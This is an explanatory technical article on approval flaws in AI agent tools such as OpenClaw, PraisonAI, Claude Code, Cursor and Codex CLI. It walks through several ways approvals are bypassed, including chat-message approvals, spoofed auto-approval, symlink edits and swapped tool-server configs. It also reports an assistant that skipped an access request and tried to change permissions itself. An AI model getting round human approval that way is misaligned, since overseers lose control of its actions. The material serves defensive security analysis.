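Programs that connect to an OpenClaw gateway have permissions called scopes. The scope operator.write lets a program send messages and use tools, and operator.approvals lets it answer approval requests. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes how a program with only the first scope could do the work of the second. Suppose Bob uses such a program on Alice's gateway:

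1. The agent proposes a shell command, and the gateway holds it for approval.
2. If Bob's program calls the approval function directly, the gateway refuses, because the program lacks operator.approvals.
3. Bob's program instead sends a chat message containing OpenClaw's approval command. The gateway accepts the message, since sending one requires only operator.write.
4. The gateway recognizes the command and calls the approval function through its own internal client, which has more privileges than Bob's program.
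5. The approval function checks the internal client's permissions, finds them sufficient and releases the shell command.

The approval channel is the confused deputy here. Bob chose which request to approve, and the gateway supplied the authority, just as Tymshare's compiler supplied the authority to open the billing file. The check at step 5 worked correctly but was applied to the wrong party. Bob could also have asked the agent to run the shell command himself, so one write-only token was enough both to request an action and to approve it.

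Miggo, which reproduces the full advisory, says version 2026.2.2 fixed the flaw. OpenClaw now requires any program that sends the approval command over a gateway connection to have the operator.approvals or operator.admin scope. Operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off text commands or stop giving write-only tokens to programs they didn't trust. The flaw mattered mainly on gateways where operators had deliberately given clients different scopes.

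Security analysts disagreed about how much privilege an attacker needed. GitLab's entry rates the required privileges as high, while the change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) shows that another rating changed from none to low. A write-only token is hard to classify because OpenClaw treats its holder as a trusted operator, but this operator was not supposed to approve anything.

Other chat commands also need permission checks. In the current version of OpenClaw, a program with operator.write can still send chat messages, but it also needs operator.admin to change the gateway's settings through one.

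### Missing checks on Discord, on Slack and in automatic approval

The February fix didn't cover Discord, where OpenClaw identifies approvers by Discord account instead of by scope. OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-41303. A Discord user who could send the agent commands could also type an approval, even if Alice had left them off the approver list. The flaw fixed in February involved the same source file.

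On Slack, OpenClaw checked approvers against the wrong list. It has separate approvals for shell commands and for the actions of plugins, which are add-ons to the gateway. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026), someone authorized to approve only shell commands could approve plugin actions too. This matters even though a person who can release shell commands already has a lot of power, because a plugin might hold credentials for an outside service that the shell can't reach.

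In another case, software answered the approval requests. OpenClaw has a client for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors and similar programs to agents. To spare the user constant questions, the client automatically approved some actions that looked harmless, such as reading a file. GitLab's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026) reports that these approvals relied on untrusted information. According to GCVE's *GHSA-7JX5-9FJG-HP4M* (2026), the client trusted the incoming label for the kind of action and matched tool names loosely. A malicious tool could therefore supply the evidence for its own approval by presenting itself as a file reader, and the user would not be asked.

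OpenClaw's *fix(acp): harden permission auto-approval policy* replaced this with a list of trusted core tools. The client now ignores the label when deciding whether to approve a request automatically, and it asks the user about any unknown tool, any dangerous tool, and any read outside the current working folder.

| Flaw | Missing check | Repair | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval sent as a chat message | May the program that sent the message approve? | OpenClaw checks that program's own scopes | 2026.2.2 |
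| Automatic approval | Is the tool's description of itself true? | Only listed tools can skip the question, and reads must stay in the working folder | 2026.2.23 |
| Discord approval | Is the person who typed the command an approver? | Typed approvals follow the approver list | 2026.3.28 |
| Slack plugin approval | May this approver decide plugin actions? | Plugin requests use their own approvers | 2026.5.12 |

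The Slack advisory doesn't explain the repair, so the table gives the rule in OpenClaw's July documentation.

Developers can avoid such gaps by putting the check inside the function that settles approval requests, so that buttons, typed commands and direct calls all go through it. The function also needs to receive the identity of whoever answered. OpenClaw already had a check in this function in February, but it examined the internal client instead of Bob's program.

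### One request on several clients

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs approval, it opens a dialog in the terminal and can send the same question to a chat app, as Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes. Alice can then answer on her laptop or her phone. Claude Code applies the first answer and closes the other question.

An answer from the phone must include the request's five-letter ID. If no open request has that ID, Claude Code ignores the answer and leaves the terminal dialog open. The ID matches an answer to its request but doesn't prove who sent it, so Anthropic tells developers to use the feature only if their chat connection authenticates the sender. They should check the sender's account, not the chat room, because otherwise anyone in the room could answer. Claude Code asks some questions only in the terminal, such as whether to trust a project or connect to a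 new MCP server.

Two answers to the same request can cause a bug if they arrive close together. Rocha's *fix(permissions): make permission resolution idempotent across clients* describes a repair for this problem in Crush, another coding agent. Suppose Alice and a colleague are both watching a session. Alice denies a request on her phone, and a moment later the colleague clicks "allow for session" on a laptop. Before the repair, Crush could obey Alice's denial but still store the colleague's permission for the session. The next time the agent tried the same action in that session, Crush would allow it without asking anyone.

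Crush now removes a request from its list of open requests in a single step, so only one answer can settle it. Crush stores a standing permission only if that answer grants one, and does so just before it releases the waiting action. It replies to any later answer that the request has already been settled. The same change fixed an older bug in which Crush swapped "once" and "for the session" when the client used a remote server, so a person who meant to approve one action might have approved many.

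Accepting the first answer works only if every answer reaches the same list of requests. According to an OpenClaw design document, its first-answer rule held only within one process (one running copy of the program) because each process kept its requests in its own memory. Two processes handling the same request could therefore accept different answers. They could avoid this by sharing a database that lets each request be settled only once.

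The other clients also need to receive the outcome, or people will keep pressing buttons that no longer work. Chat SDK replaces the buttons on the approval card with a line showing the outcome. This prevents late clicks and leaves a record in the conversation.

Accepting the first answer guarantees that each request has a single outcome. This works well for one person with two devices. In a team, though, one member's hasty approval takes effect even if another member, after careful thought, rejects the request three seconds later. A team might therefore want two approvals for serious actions, even though this takes longer.

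If nobody answers an approval request for a shell command before the deadline, OpenClaw refuses the command. Its design document also mentions a plugin setting that approves the action instead. That setting may be convenient for routine work, but the approval record then contains no human decision.

### Proof that a person answered

Vuppala argues in Biometric Update that an agent that can approve its own requests makes the approval record worthless. An entry such as "answered by Alice" is useful only because it is independent evidence about an action the model chose. If the agent can create that entry, the same mistake or planted instruction can produce both the action and its approval. Real approvals lose their value too, because someone reading the log can't tell them from the agent's.

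An agent may try to bypass approval even without an attacker. Vuppala's team tested an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself.

An agent might answer for Alice by using a browser in which she is signed in, or by running the gateway's command-line program with her saved credentials. It might also change the settings so the gateway no longer asks. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* concerns an OpenClaw guard on settings changes made by the agent. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the guard's list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. OpenClaw kept the severity high even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable feature, because the language model is not a trusted principal under its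 security model.

Several kinds of evidence can show that a person answered:

- **A signed-in session** shows only that the answer came through Alice's login, which the agent may be able to use.
- **A signed click** is better. Chat SDK verifies the chat platform's signature on each click, so another program can't simply claim that Alice pressed the button. But the signature identifies her account, and an agent that controls her browser might click there as well.
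- **A separate approval program** keeps the answer out of the conversation with the agent. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. People talk to the agent through Telegram but approve its network requests in a terminal program. This protects the answer as long as the agent can't reach that terminal.
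- **A passkey tap or a biometric check** requires something the agent can't produce by writing text or calling a tool. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device uses after its owner confirms, for example by touching it. A biometric check with liveness detection looks for a live person instead of a photo or recording.

Vuppala recommends requiring the last kind for riskier actions, but this is a practitioner's opinion and he reports no measurements. Even a passkey shows only that someone confirmed, not that they read the question, so he also wants the record to include what the person saw. Even then, a system can display one command and run another. For access requests, his design rechecks the approver's authority over the dashboard just before making the change.

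### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's defaults also reflect its rule that the people on one gateway must trust each other. According to OpenClaw, an agent running outside a sandbox can normally read every session on the gateway, including other people's conversations. OpenClaw doesn't consider this default a vulnerability.

OpenClaw treated the four approval flaws as vulnerabilities, even though it doesn't support a gateway that Alice shares with a hostile Bob. According to the Slack advisory, the gateway's operators remain trusted unless someone crosses a separate boundary, such as an approval or an allowlist. Bob crosses such a boundary if he approves a command without permission.

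There is a good case for running separate gateways under separate operating-system users, because this doesn't depend on every check in OpenClaw being right. A gateway that keeps everyone's credentials in one place and runs commands under one user name can expose all the credentials through a single missing check, and the advisories show how easily developers miss one. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes an experimental tool that sets up separate gateways, giving each customer one in its own container, with its own credentials and network.

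The case against it is that OpenClaw's features can lead people to expect more protection than OpenClaw promises. An administrator can give Bob a "guest" role that lets him start his own sessions but not approve commands, and can require a sandbox that he doesn't share with other guests. The documentation recommends separate gateways for hostile users, but the same page lists precautions to take "before admitting people you do not trust with the Gateway host." A reader could easily conclude that such people may share a gateway.

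These controls also depend on how people sign in. Anyone who uses the gateway's shared password over its web interface gets the full default set of scopes, even after asking for fewer. An ordinary device token isn't tied to a person, so once an administrator sets up roles, OpenClaw stops giving reusable tokens to people who sign in with a verified identity. PraisonAI's *Gateway Operator Scopes* describes a similar default, in which every authenticated client gets all scopes, including the approval scope, unless the operator configures a policy.

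Trust among teammates also doesn't protect against strangers whose text reaches the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* argues that OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted content, such as web pages and messages, and its most powerful tools. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, but the concern applies even to a gateway that only Alice uses. OpenClaw's answer is that operators should assume someone can manipulate the model and should limit what the model can reach. The advice is sound, but it leaves much of the work to the operator, and OpenClaw's default of running shell commands without asking doesn't follow it.

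The safest arrangement for Alice and Bob is to run a second gateway for the team channel under a different operating-system user, with credentials only for the project tracker. Bob could then answer every approval request on that gateway without being able to release Alice's mail or run a command under her name.

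## What an approval covers

Even if only Alice can answer an approval request, her "yes" may permit more than she intended. The scope of an approval is the set of actions it permits. Depending on the software, the same button can approve any use of a tool, one program, a command with exact arguments, or an effect on a particular object.

### Four scopes for one "yes"

Suppose Alice approves the command `rm -r build-old`, which deletes the folder "build-old", but the next call to reach the gateway is slightly or very different. Whether it runs depends on what the approval covers:

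| What the approval covers | The same command, after a colleague has put new files in the folder | The same deletion, written with "./build-old" | Deleting her photos | Printing her saved passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shell tool | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The program `rm` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks again |
| The exact text of the command | Runs | Asks again | Asks again | Asks again |
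| Deleting this folder with its present contents | Asks again | Runs | Asks again | Asks again |

The last row is closest to what Alice agreed to. An approval of the exact text is too broad in one case, because it lets the command delete her colleague's files, and too narrow in another, because it makes her approve the same deletion twice.

Products let operators set the scope of an approval in different ways. In Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, an operator can require human approval for every call to a named tool or only for calls with certain arguments. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, a plain name also matches longer names that begin with it, so a rule for "bash" also covers "bash_session". OpenClaw's list of permitted commands can name a program alone or add a pattern for its arguments. An entry can let Python run only `safe.py`, but this restriction has no effect if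 another entry permits Python without a pattern.

The less an approval covers, the more often the user is asked for a new one. GitLab's assistant, Duo, first recognized approved calls by a hash, a short fingerprint of the call that changes if any character does. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* notes that even a slightly different call then needed a new approval, and describes a plan for approvals that cover whole groups of calls, such as everything run through the package manager npm. Group approvals are more convenient, but npm can run scripts that a project defines, so approving all npm calls may permit a lot.

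An attacker can also exploit people's tendency to stop reading approval requests when they get many of them. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, simulated an agent that floods its owner with requests. The flood succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even against a defense that bound each approval exactly and limited the number of requests. The approver was a computer model of a person, so these figures don't measure how often real people give in.

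### PraisonAI's approvals by tool name

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a flaw, CVE-2026-56074, in which approving one shell command permitted all later ones. As OSV's *PraisonAI* (2026) describes it:

1. The agent proposes a command that lists a directory.
2. The prompt shows the full command and asks, "Do you want to execute this critical risk tool?"
3. The user agrees, and PraisonAI adds the tool's name, `execute_command`, to a set of approved tools.
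4. The agent proposes a different command, which prints the user's API keys.
5. PraisonAI finds `execute_command` in the set and runs the command without asking.

PraisonAI's approval prompt suggested that the user was approving one command, but the stored approval did not include the command. The approval lasted for the whole execution context, roughly one run of the agent. PraisonAI had a function for clearing approvals, but its tool-running code never called it. PraisonAI also passed all its environment variables, which often include API keys and passwords, to every command. After the user approved a harmless command, a planted instruction could therefore make the agent run another that collected these secrets.

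For critical-risk tools, the advisory recommends either storing a hash of the tool's name and arguments or asking for approval every time. With the hash, approval to list a directory would not cover a command that prints keys. An identical command could still run repeatedly, though, and because the hash leaves out the working folder, approval for "delete build-old" in one project could match the same command in another. The advisory also recommends removing variables with names like "KEY" or "PASSWORD" before running a command.

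OSV lists the fixed version as 4.5.128, while NVD's *CVE-2026-56074* lists it as 1.5.128. NVD's number is probably right, because the newest release in OSV's list of affected versions is 1.5.145.

The same kind of mistake appeared again in July. NVD's *CVE-2026-60087* (2026) reports that PraisonAI before version 1.6.78 cached approvals by tool name, so approving a harmless operation could permit dangerous file writes later in the session. The entry doesn't explain the recurrence, but the April repair may have covered only critical-risk tools, as the advisory had suggested, and PraisonAI may have given file writing a lower rating.

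### When the prompt shows a different command

PraisonAI at least displayed the first command correctly. Two OpenClaw flaws could make the prompt itself wrong.

In the first, GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq, OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of the command's parts before it displayed the command and recorded the approval, but then ran the original command. A program's file name can end in a space, so "deploy" and "deploy " can be two different programs. Alice would see and approve "deploy", and OpenClaw would run "deploy ". The attacker needed some influence over the command and a matching approval. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates the severity as medium and lists version 2026.2.25 as the fix.

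In the second, GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9, OpenClaw shortened very long commands in the approval window but ran the full text. An attacker could hide the harmful part of a command beyond the cut, after a harmless beginning. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates this flaw 8 out of 10 for severity. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.18, and Corgea's *OpenClaw* advises operators who haven't upgraded not to approve unusually long commands.

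Checking that the command hadn't changed after approval would not have caught the second flaw, because the full command never changed. Binding the approval protects Alice only if the prompt shows her everything it is bound to.

### GhostApproval

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported a flaw of this kind in several coding assistants. According to its report, *GhostApproval*, all six products Wiz tested were vulnerable in some form. One of the six, Antigravity, is a Google product, and SecurityWeek notes that Google owns Wiz.

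The attack uses a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects programs to another file. An attacker publishes a project containing a link named `project_settings.json`. The link points to a file outside the project that lists the keys allowed to log in to a developer's computer. The project's instructions say to add a line containing the attacker's key to `project_settings.json`. When the developer asks the assistant to set up the project, it follows the instructions and writes the key to the login file. The attacker can then log in without a password if they can reach the computer over the network.

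In one Claude Code test, the model's reasoning correctly described `project_settings.json` as a shell configuration file, but the prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The developer therefore had less information than the model.

| Product | What Wiz found | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | It wrote to the file first and then offered an "Undo" button | Amazon fixed it in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
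| Claude Code | The prompt named the link, not the file it led to | Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model; later versions warn the user |
| Augment | It read and wrote through links without asking | Augment acknowledged the report and promised an update, but had sent none by publication |
| Cursor | The user approved a change to the link, and Cursor wrote to the other file | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
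| Google Antigravity | The permission window showed the link's path | Google fixed it in May 2026 |
| Windsurf | It wrote to the file before the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons appeared | Cognition, which makes Windsurf, acknowledged the report in June but sent no further update |

Only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed a misleading prompt before writing to a file. The other three wrote without waiting for the user's answer, so a more accurate prompt would not have protected their users. Wiz recommends following links before showing a prompt, warning about files outside the project, and never writing before the user agrees.

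Anthropic argued that the user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. This argument has some merit, since a developer who trusts a malicious project can be harmed in many other ways, such as by running its build script. But Claude Code asks about edits even in a trusted folder, which would be pointless if trusting the folder were enough. If the question names the wrong file, the developer's answer is weak evidence of what they would allow.

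The two companies also disagree about the dates. Anthropic told Wiz on July 7 that, after an internal review, it had shipped a warning about links in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz still lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both accounts could be true if the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested, but Wiz's page doesn't settle this. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 on follow links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

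### One canonical form of the action

In each case, the software used two mismatched descriptions of the same action. PraisonAI displayed a command but stored a tool name. OpenClaw displayed a trimmed or shortened command and ran the original. Claude Code displayed a link's name and wrote to the file behind it.

This suggests a rule: the software should produce one canonical form of the action, a complete description in a fixed format, and then display, approve and execute that same form. For a shell command on Alice's gateway, this could work as follows:

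1. The gateway replaces every name with what it refers to. It finds the program's full location, follows links to the final file, and writes out the working folder in full.
2. It stores the result in a fixed format.
3. It creates the prompt from the stored form, with nothing hidden or shortened.
4. It ties Alice's answer to a hash of the stored form.
5. It runs the stored form and doesn't accept a new copy of the command from the agent.

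If C(a) is the canonical form of an action a, the format should meet two conditions:

- If C(a) = C(b), then a and b do the same thing.
- If a and b do the same thing, then C(a) = C(b).

The first condition prevents an approval of one action from authorizing another. OpenClaw broke this condition by trimming spaces from commands, which gave "deploy" and "deploy " the same form even though they were different programs. Cleaning up a command can therefore be dangerous if it removes a difference that affects what runs.

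The second condition means Alice doesn't have to approve the same deletion again when the command is written differently. It also matters for refusals, since an agent could otherwise get around a rule against one command by rewriting it. *CAVA* (2026) makes this objection to policies based only on a command's text. *Faramesh* (2026) requires that actions with the same meaning get the same decision. But no program can determine for every pair of commands whether they do the same thing, so software can only approximate the second condition. When software can't tell whether two commands are equivalent, it should treat them as different, because the usual downside is one more question.

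Different canonical forms must also look different in the approval prompt. OpenClaw shortened the commands it displayed, so two long commands with the same beginning looked identical to the approver.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that follows the rule. They took the idea partly from European payment regulation, which ties a payment code to the amount and the payee and makes it invalid if either changes. Their gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent. It converts each tool call into a fixed description and creates the approval card from it. A passkey on the user's phone signs the description's hash, and the gateway executes only the stored description. The agent may add an explanation, but the card shows it in a box marked as untrusted.

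In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address. The researchers gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, but all 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks in this experiment, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though Kodathala and colleagues attribute most of these refusals to placeholder text in the test material.

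No people took part, so the study doesn't show how carefully someone like Alice would read the card. It does support the narrower claim that an approver can't catch what the prompt leaves out. The phone added no measurable protection over a card that trusted software displayed on the agent's machine. This suggests most of the benefit in these tests came from the accurate display, although a phone should still help if an attacker controls the agent's machine.

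### A script that changes after approval

The rule is harder to apply when a command refers to something that can change. Suppose Alice approves running `deploy.sh`, a script in her project. The agent then rewrites the file before running it. The program, the arguments and the folder all match the approval, but the script now does something else.

OpenClaw had this flaw, and fixing it took several attempts. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), a change on March 7 tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. The next day, a review found that the change missed scripts run with Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. A change on March 9 added them. With these changes, OpenClaw took a snapshot of the script when Alice approved the command, and refused to run the script if it no longer matched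 the snapshot.

That still left the same problem with two more script runners, tsx and jiti, as OSV's *OpenClaw* describes. OSV's *Unbound Interpreter and Runtime Commands Bypass in node-host Approval* (2026) covers a flaw in versions before 2026.3.11 involving commands for which OpenClaw couldn't identify an exact file to bind. A list of known script runners will always miss some, so it seems safer to refuse whatever the software can't analyze. According to its documentation, OpenClaw now doesn't let an interpreter or runtime command run on an approval if it can't identify exactly one local file for that command.

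The canonical form of a script therefore has to include its contents as well as its name. But a script can load other files, and those can change while the main file stays the same. OpenClaw calls its file binding "best-effort" for this reason. A matching snapshot also proves only that the script hasn't changed since Alice approved it. If the agent had put harmful code in the script beforehand, and she approved it without opening the file, the snapshot would still match.

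Links have a similar weakness. If the gateway follows a link to create the prompt and then follows it again to write the file, someone can redirect the link in between. The gateway has to write to the file it showed Alice or refuse the write.

### A command with effects nobody listed

An approved command sometimes does more than the approver expected, even when the command and all the files it names stay the same. Wang (2026) tested this in *Approval Laundering* with Claude Code and the version control program Git. The approved command was `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves selected changes to a project's history. The test project had a hook (a script that Git runs automatically before each commit) that added every changed file Git was already tracking. The agent ran exactly the approved command, but in 9 of 20 runs the commit included an edit to a file of scratch notes that wasn't supposed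 to be in it.

The experiment involved no attacker or planted instruction. Wang installed the hook for the experiment, so the 45% rate doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary projects, and with 20 runs the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 66%. One could also object that a developer who installs such a hook expects it to run. Wang counts the extra file as unapproved because it doesn't appear in the text of the command. This standard is reasonable for someone like Alice approving from her phone, but less so for the person who wrote the hook.

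Wang writes the effects of a command as E(c, σ), where c is the command and σ is the state of the machine when it runs, including its hooks and settings. An approval can fix c exactly without fixing σ. A script snapshot helps because it fixes one more part of σ, but nobody can list every part that might change the effects.

Tying approvals to more details didn't solve the problem in Wang's tests. He built a token that tied each approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. It stopped a second agent from using an approval given to the first, but changed the outcome in only one of the 20 Git runs. Wang's paper is a working draft about a single product, but the reason for the result is general. None of the recorded facts had changed, so the approval still matched.

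One answer is to approve the effect instead of the command. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes EffectMatch, a system in which each approval specifies the objects the agent may change, the permitted changes, and what must stay the same. The system compares the observed changes with the approved ones. If the target or its state changes before the agent acts, the approval is no longer valid. For Wang's commit, the approval could list the files to include, and including the scratch notes would violate it.

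Someone has to write such a description for each kind of task. In the experiments on independent approval, the researchers wrote the specifications by hand, including one for canceling an order. That is manageable for a tool with a few well-defined effects, but a shell command can do almost anything, and Alice could hardly list everything it should not affect.

For shell commands, limiting the possible effects in advance may be more practical. If the gateway runs a command in a sandbox that can write only to the website project and has no network access, Alice doesn't need to predict what a hook will do elsewhere. The hook could still add the wrong file to a commit inside the project. The gateway could also offer a tool that commits only the files listed in its arguments and runs no hooks, although some teams rely on hooks to check their code.

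Comparing effects afterwards prevents harm only if the system can hold back the changes until the comparison is done. It can hold back a local commit, which Alice can also undo, but it can't take back an email that has already been sent.

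## Approvals remembered across sessions

Even an accurate approval prompt takes time to read, and a coding agent may show dozens or hundreds a day. Most products therefore let people answer once and apply that answer to later requests. By then, the files or tools involved may have changed.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents a developer from starting a large task and walking away, because the agent keeps stopping to ask. People also stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

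Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. A high rate alone is weak evidence that users approve prompts carelessly, since most commands are harmless and people should approve them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but that may be because they want a different design, not because they read plans more carefully than prompts.

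An experiment in the same post gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

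The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Alice would. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest. Anthropic published the study to support auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is hard to explain if people read every prompt.

Many users avoid approval prompts by saving broad permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic's figures seem to mean that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

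Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The reviewing model can also apply an old approval too broadly. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as covering the action.

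### What each answer leaves behind

A remembered approval needs a key, the information that software uses to find it again. The key determines which later requests inherit the approval. Claude Code has used several:

| Alice's answer | What Claude Code keeps | Key | What inherits the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow this call once | No standing permission | None | Nothing |
| Allow file edits for this session | A permission that it doesn't save to a settings file | The current session | Later edits in that session |
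| Don't ask again for this command | A rule in the project's local settings | A command pattern | Matching commands in later sessions on the project |
| Trust this folder | A record that she trusts the folder | The folder's location | Every later session there |
| Approve this tool server | The server's name | The name | Later sessions on the project, for any server with that name |

In Haddley's *Claude Code (Part 4)*, choosing "don't ask again" for PowerShell made Claude Code save the rule `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which covers every PowerShell command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. That prevents hidden permissions, but users can still approve very broad ones, such as all PowerShell commands.

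Folder trust carries over between sessions, except when someone starts Claude Code directly in their home directory. Anthropic limits that trust to the current session, so the trust prompt appears again at the next launch.

The approval in the last row of the table looks the narrowest but has the weakest key. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt examined versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 of Claude Code. When a project listed a tool server, the prompt showed the command that would start it, but Claude Code stored only the server's name. Belt approved a server called "helper" and then replaced its script. In the next session, Claude Code started the new script without prompting for approval.

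The comparison also treated all punctuation in names as the same, so "web-tools" and "web_tools" shared an approval. If the user had approved all of a project's servers at once, a server with a new name would also start. Anthropic closed Belt's report as "Informative", reasoning that anyone who can change the project's files is already significantly trusted there.

PraisonAI's key, the tool name, was similarly weak, but its approvals ended with the run. The records Belt and Anthropic describe for Claude Code's folder and server approvals have no end date. None of the keys in the table identifies a person, so on a shared gateway Bob's sessions would inherit Alice's answers, as with OpenClaw's "allow always".

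### Mindgard's study of three coding agents

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports this problem in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each can read a list of tool servers from a file inside the project and start them automatically. Mindgard tested the following sequence:

1. A developer opens a project with a harmless list of tool servers and trusts the folder.
2. Someone changes the list through an ordinary commit, so that an existing entry starts a different program.
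3. The developer downloads the latest version of the project and reopens the agent.
4. The agent starts the new program without asking.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which software checks something once and uses it later, after it may have changed. The new program runs with the developer's rights, so it can read their files and passwords. In the Gemini test, the program only created a marker file to prove it had run.

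| Product | What differed | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit the gap through other project files. Some run commands, while others leak data or plant instructions | Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". Trusting a project includes its ongoing contents, and users should rely on code review |
| Codex CLI | The same file can also change the sandbox, the approval policy and the model provider | OpenAI closed it as "Informational". The project was already trusted, and more prompts could cause approval fatigue |
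| Gemini CLI | The first trust prompt lists the project's tool servers, but later changes cause no new prompt | Google closed it as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior" |

The Codex case seems the most serious in one respect, because if a commit can change the approval policy, a user's old decision to trust a folder can affect whether Codex prompts the user about later commands at all. Mindgard also says Codex computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to revoke that trust.

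All three companies received the reports in February 2026. In August, Codex CLI 0.147.0 added a stricter trust prompt, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). Codex now asks the developer before loading any project configuration from an unfamiliar folder. If the developer declines, Codex ignores the project's settings, scripts and tool servers. Vaughan describes the prompt as a one-time question, so it protects people who open a malicious project for the first time, but not people whose trusted project later changes.

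Claude Code has also tightened its first-use checks. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026) records a March fix for a bug that silently enabled every tool server in a project on the first run. Since version 2.1.207, approvals in a project's local settings file generally take effect only after the user has trusted the folder. Anthropic documents a command that clears a project's server approvals, but doesn't mention asking the user again when an approved server's command changes.

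When a script runs Claude Code without a person present, the program can't show an approval prompt, so it loads the project's servers without asking. A user can still block a named server in the settings or exclude the project's settings.

### A pull request that runs before anyone reviews it

In Mindgard's sequence, the attacker must first get a change into the version of the project the developer uses. In Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), Kev Breen describes a case he found that doesn't require this step.

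Suppose Alice maintains an open source project and trusted its folder in Claude Code months ago. A stranger proposes a change on a branch (a separate version of the project) that adds a tool server with a familiar name. Alice switches to the branch to review it and opens Claude Code. Before she types anything, Claude Code starts the server, which is the attacker's program, to find out which tools it offers. Breen demonstrated this on a copy of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites, and reports that it works even if the user isn't signed in to Claude.

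Anthropic replied that Claude Code was working as designed. The trust decision covers the project's configuration and anything "subsequently checked out into it, including other branches," so the prompt isn't meant to protect against a malicious branch in a trusted project. Anthropic also didn't consider sign-in a security boundary for local tool servers.

According to Anthropic, a project's tool servers have their own approval prompt in addition to the one for the folder, but Breen describes only the folder prompt, which the user had accepted earlier. The project's settings file may have approved its own servers. Claude Code ignores such approvals in an untrusted folder, but this folder was trusted. Alternatively, Breen may have approved all project servers earlier. Neither his account nor Anthropic's reply confirms either explanation, though Anthropic didn't dispute the result.

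### Cursor's fix

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had nearly the same flaw as the one Belt found. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how Cursor tied approval of a tool server to the server's name. After a user approved a harmless command, an attacker could replace it, and the new command would run each time the user opened the project. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

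The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. Its release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, required a new approval.

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists a severity of 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to change a branch the user was working on, or a way to write files on the user's computer. Anthropic cited the same requirement as a reason not to treat Belt's report as a vulnerability, so the two companies disagreed more about what the approval was supposed to protect than about the facts.

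### Does trusting a project include its future contents?

The vendors argue that trusting a project means trusting the people and process that maintain it. Projects change every day, and nobody would use an agent that asked about each change. Teams can already catch malicious changes in code review before a merge. As with GhostApproval, a malicious change can also do harm through the build script, so a prompt for tool servers would block only one route. It would also add to the prompts that people already approve without reading.

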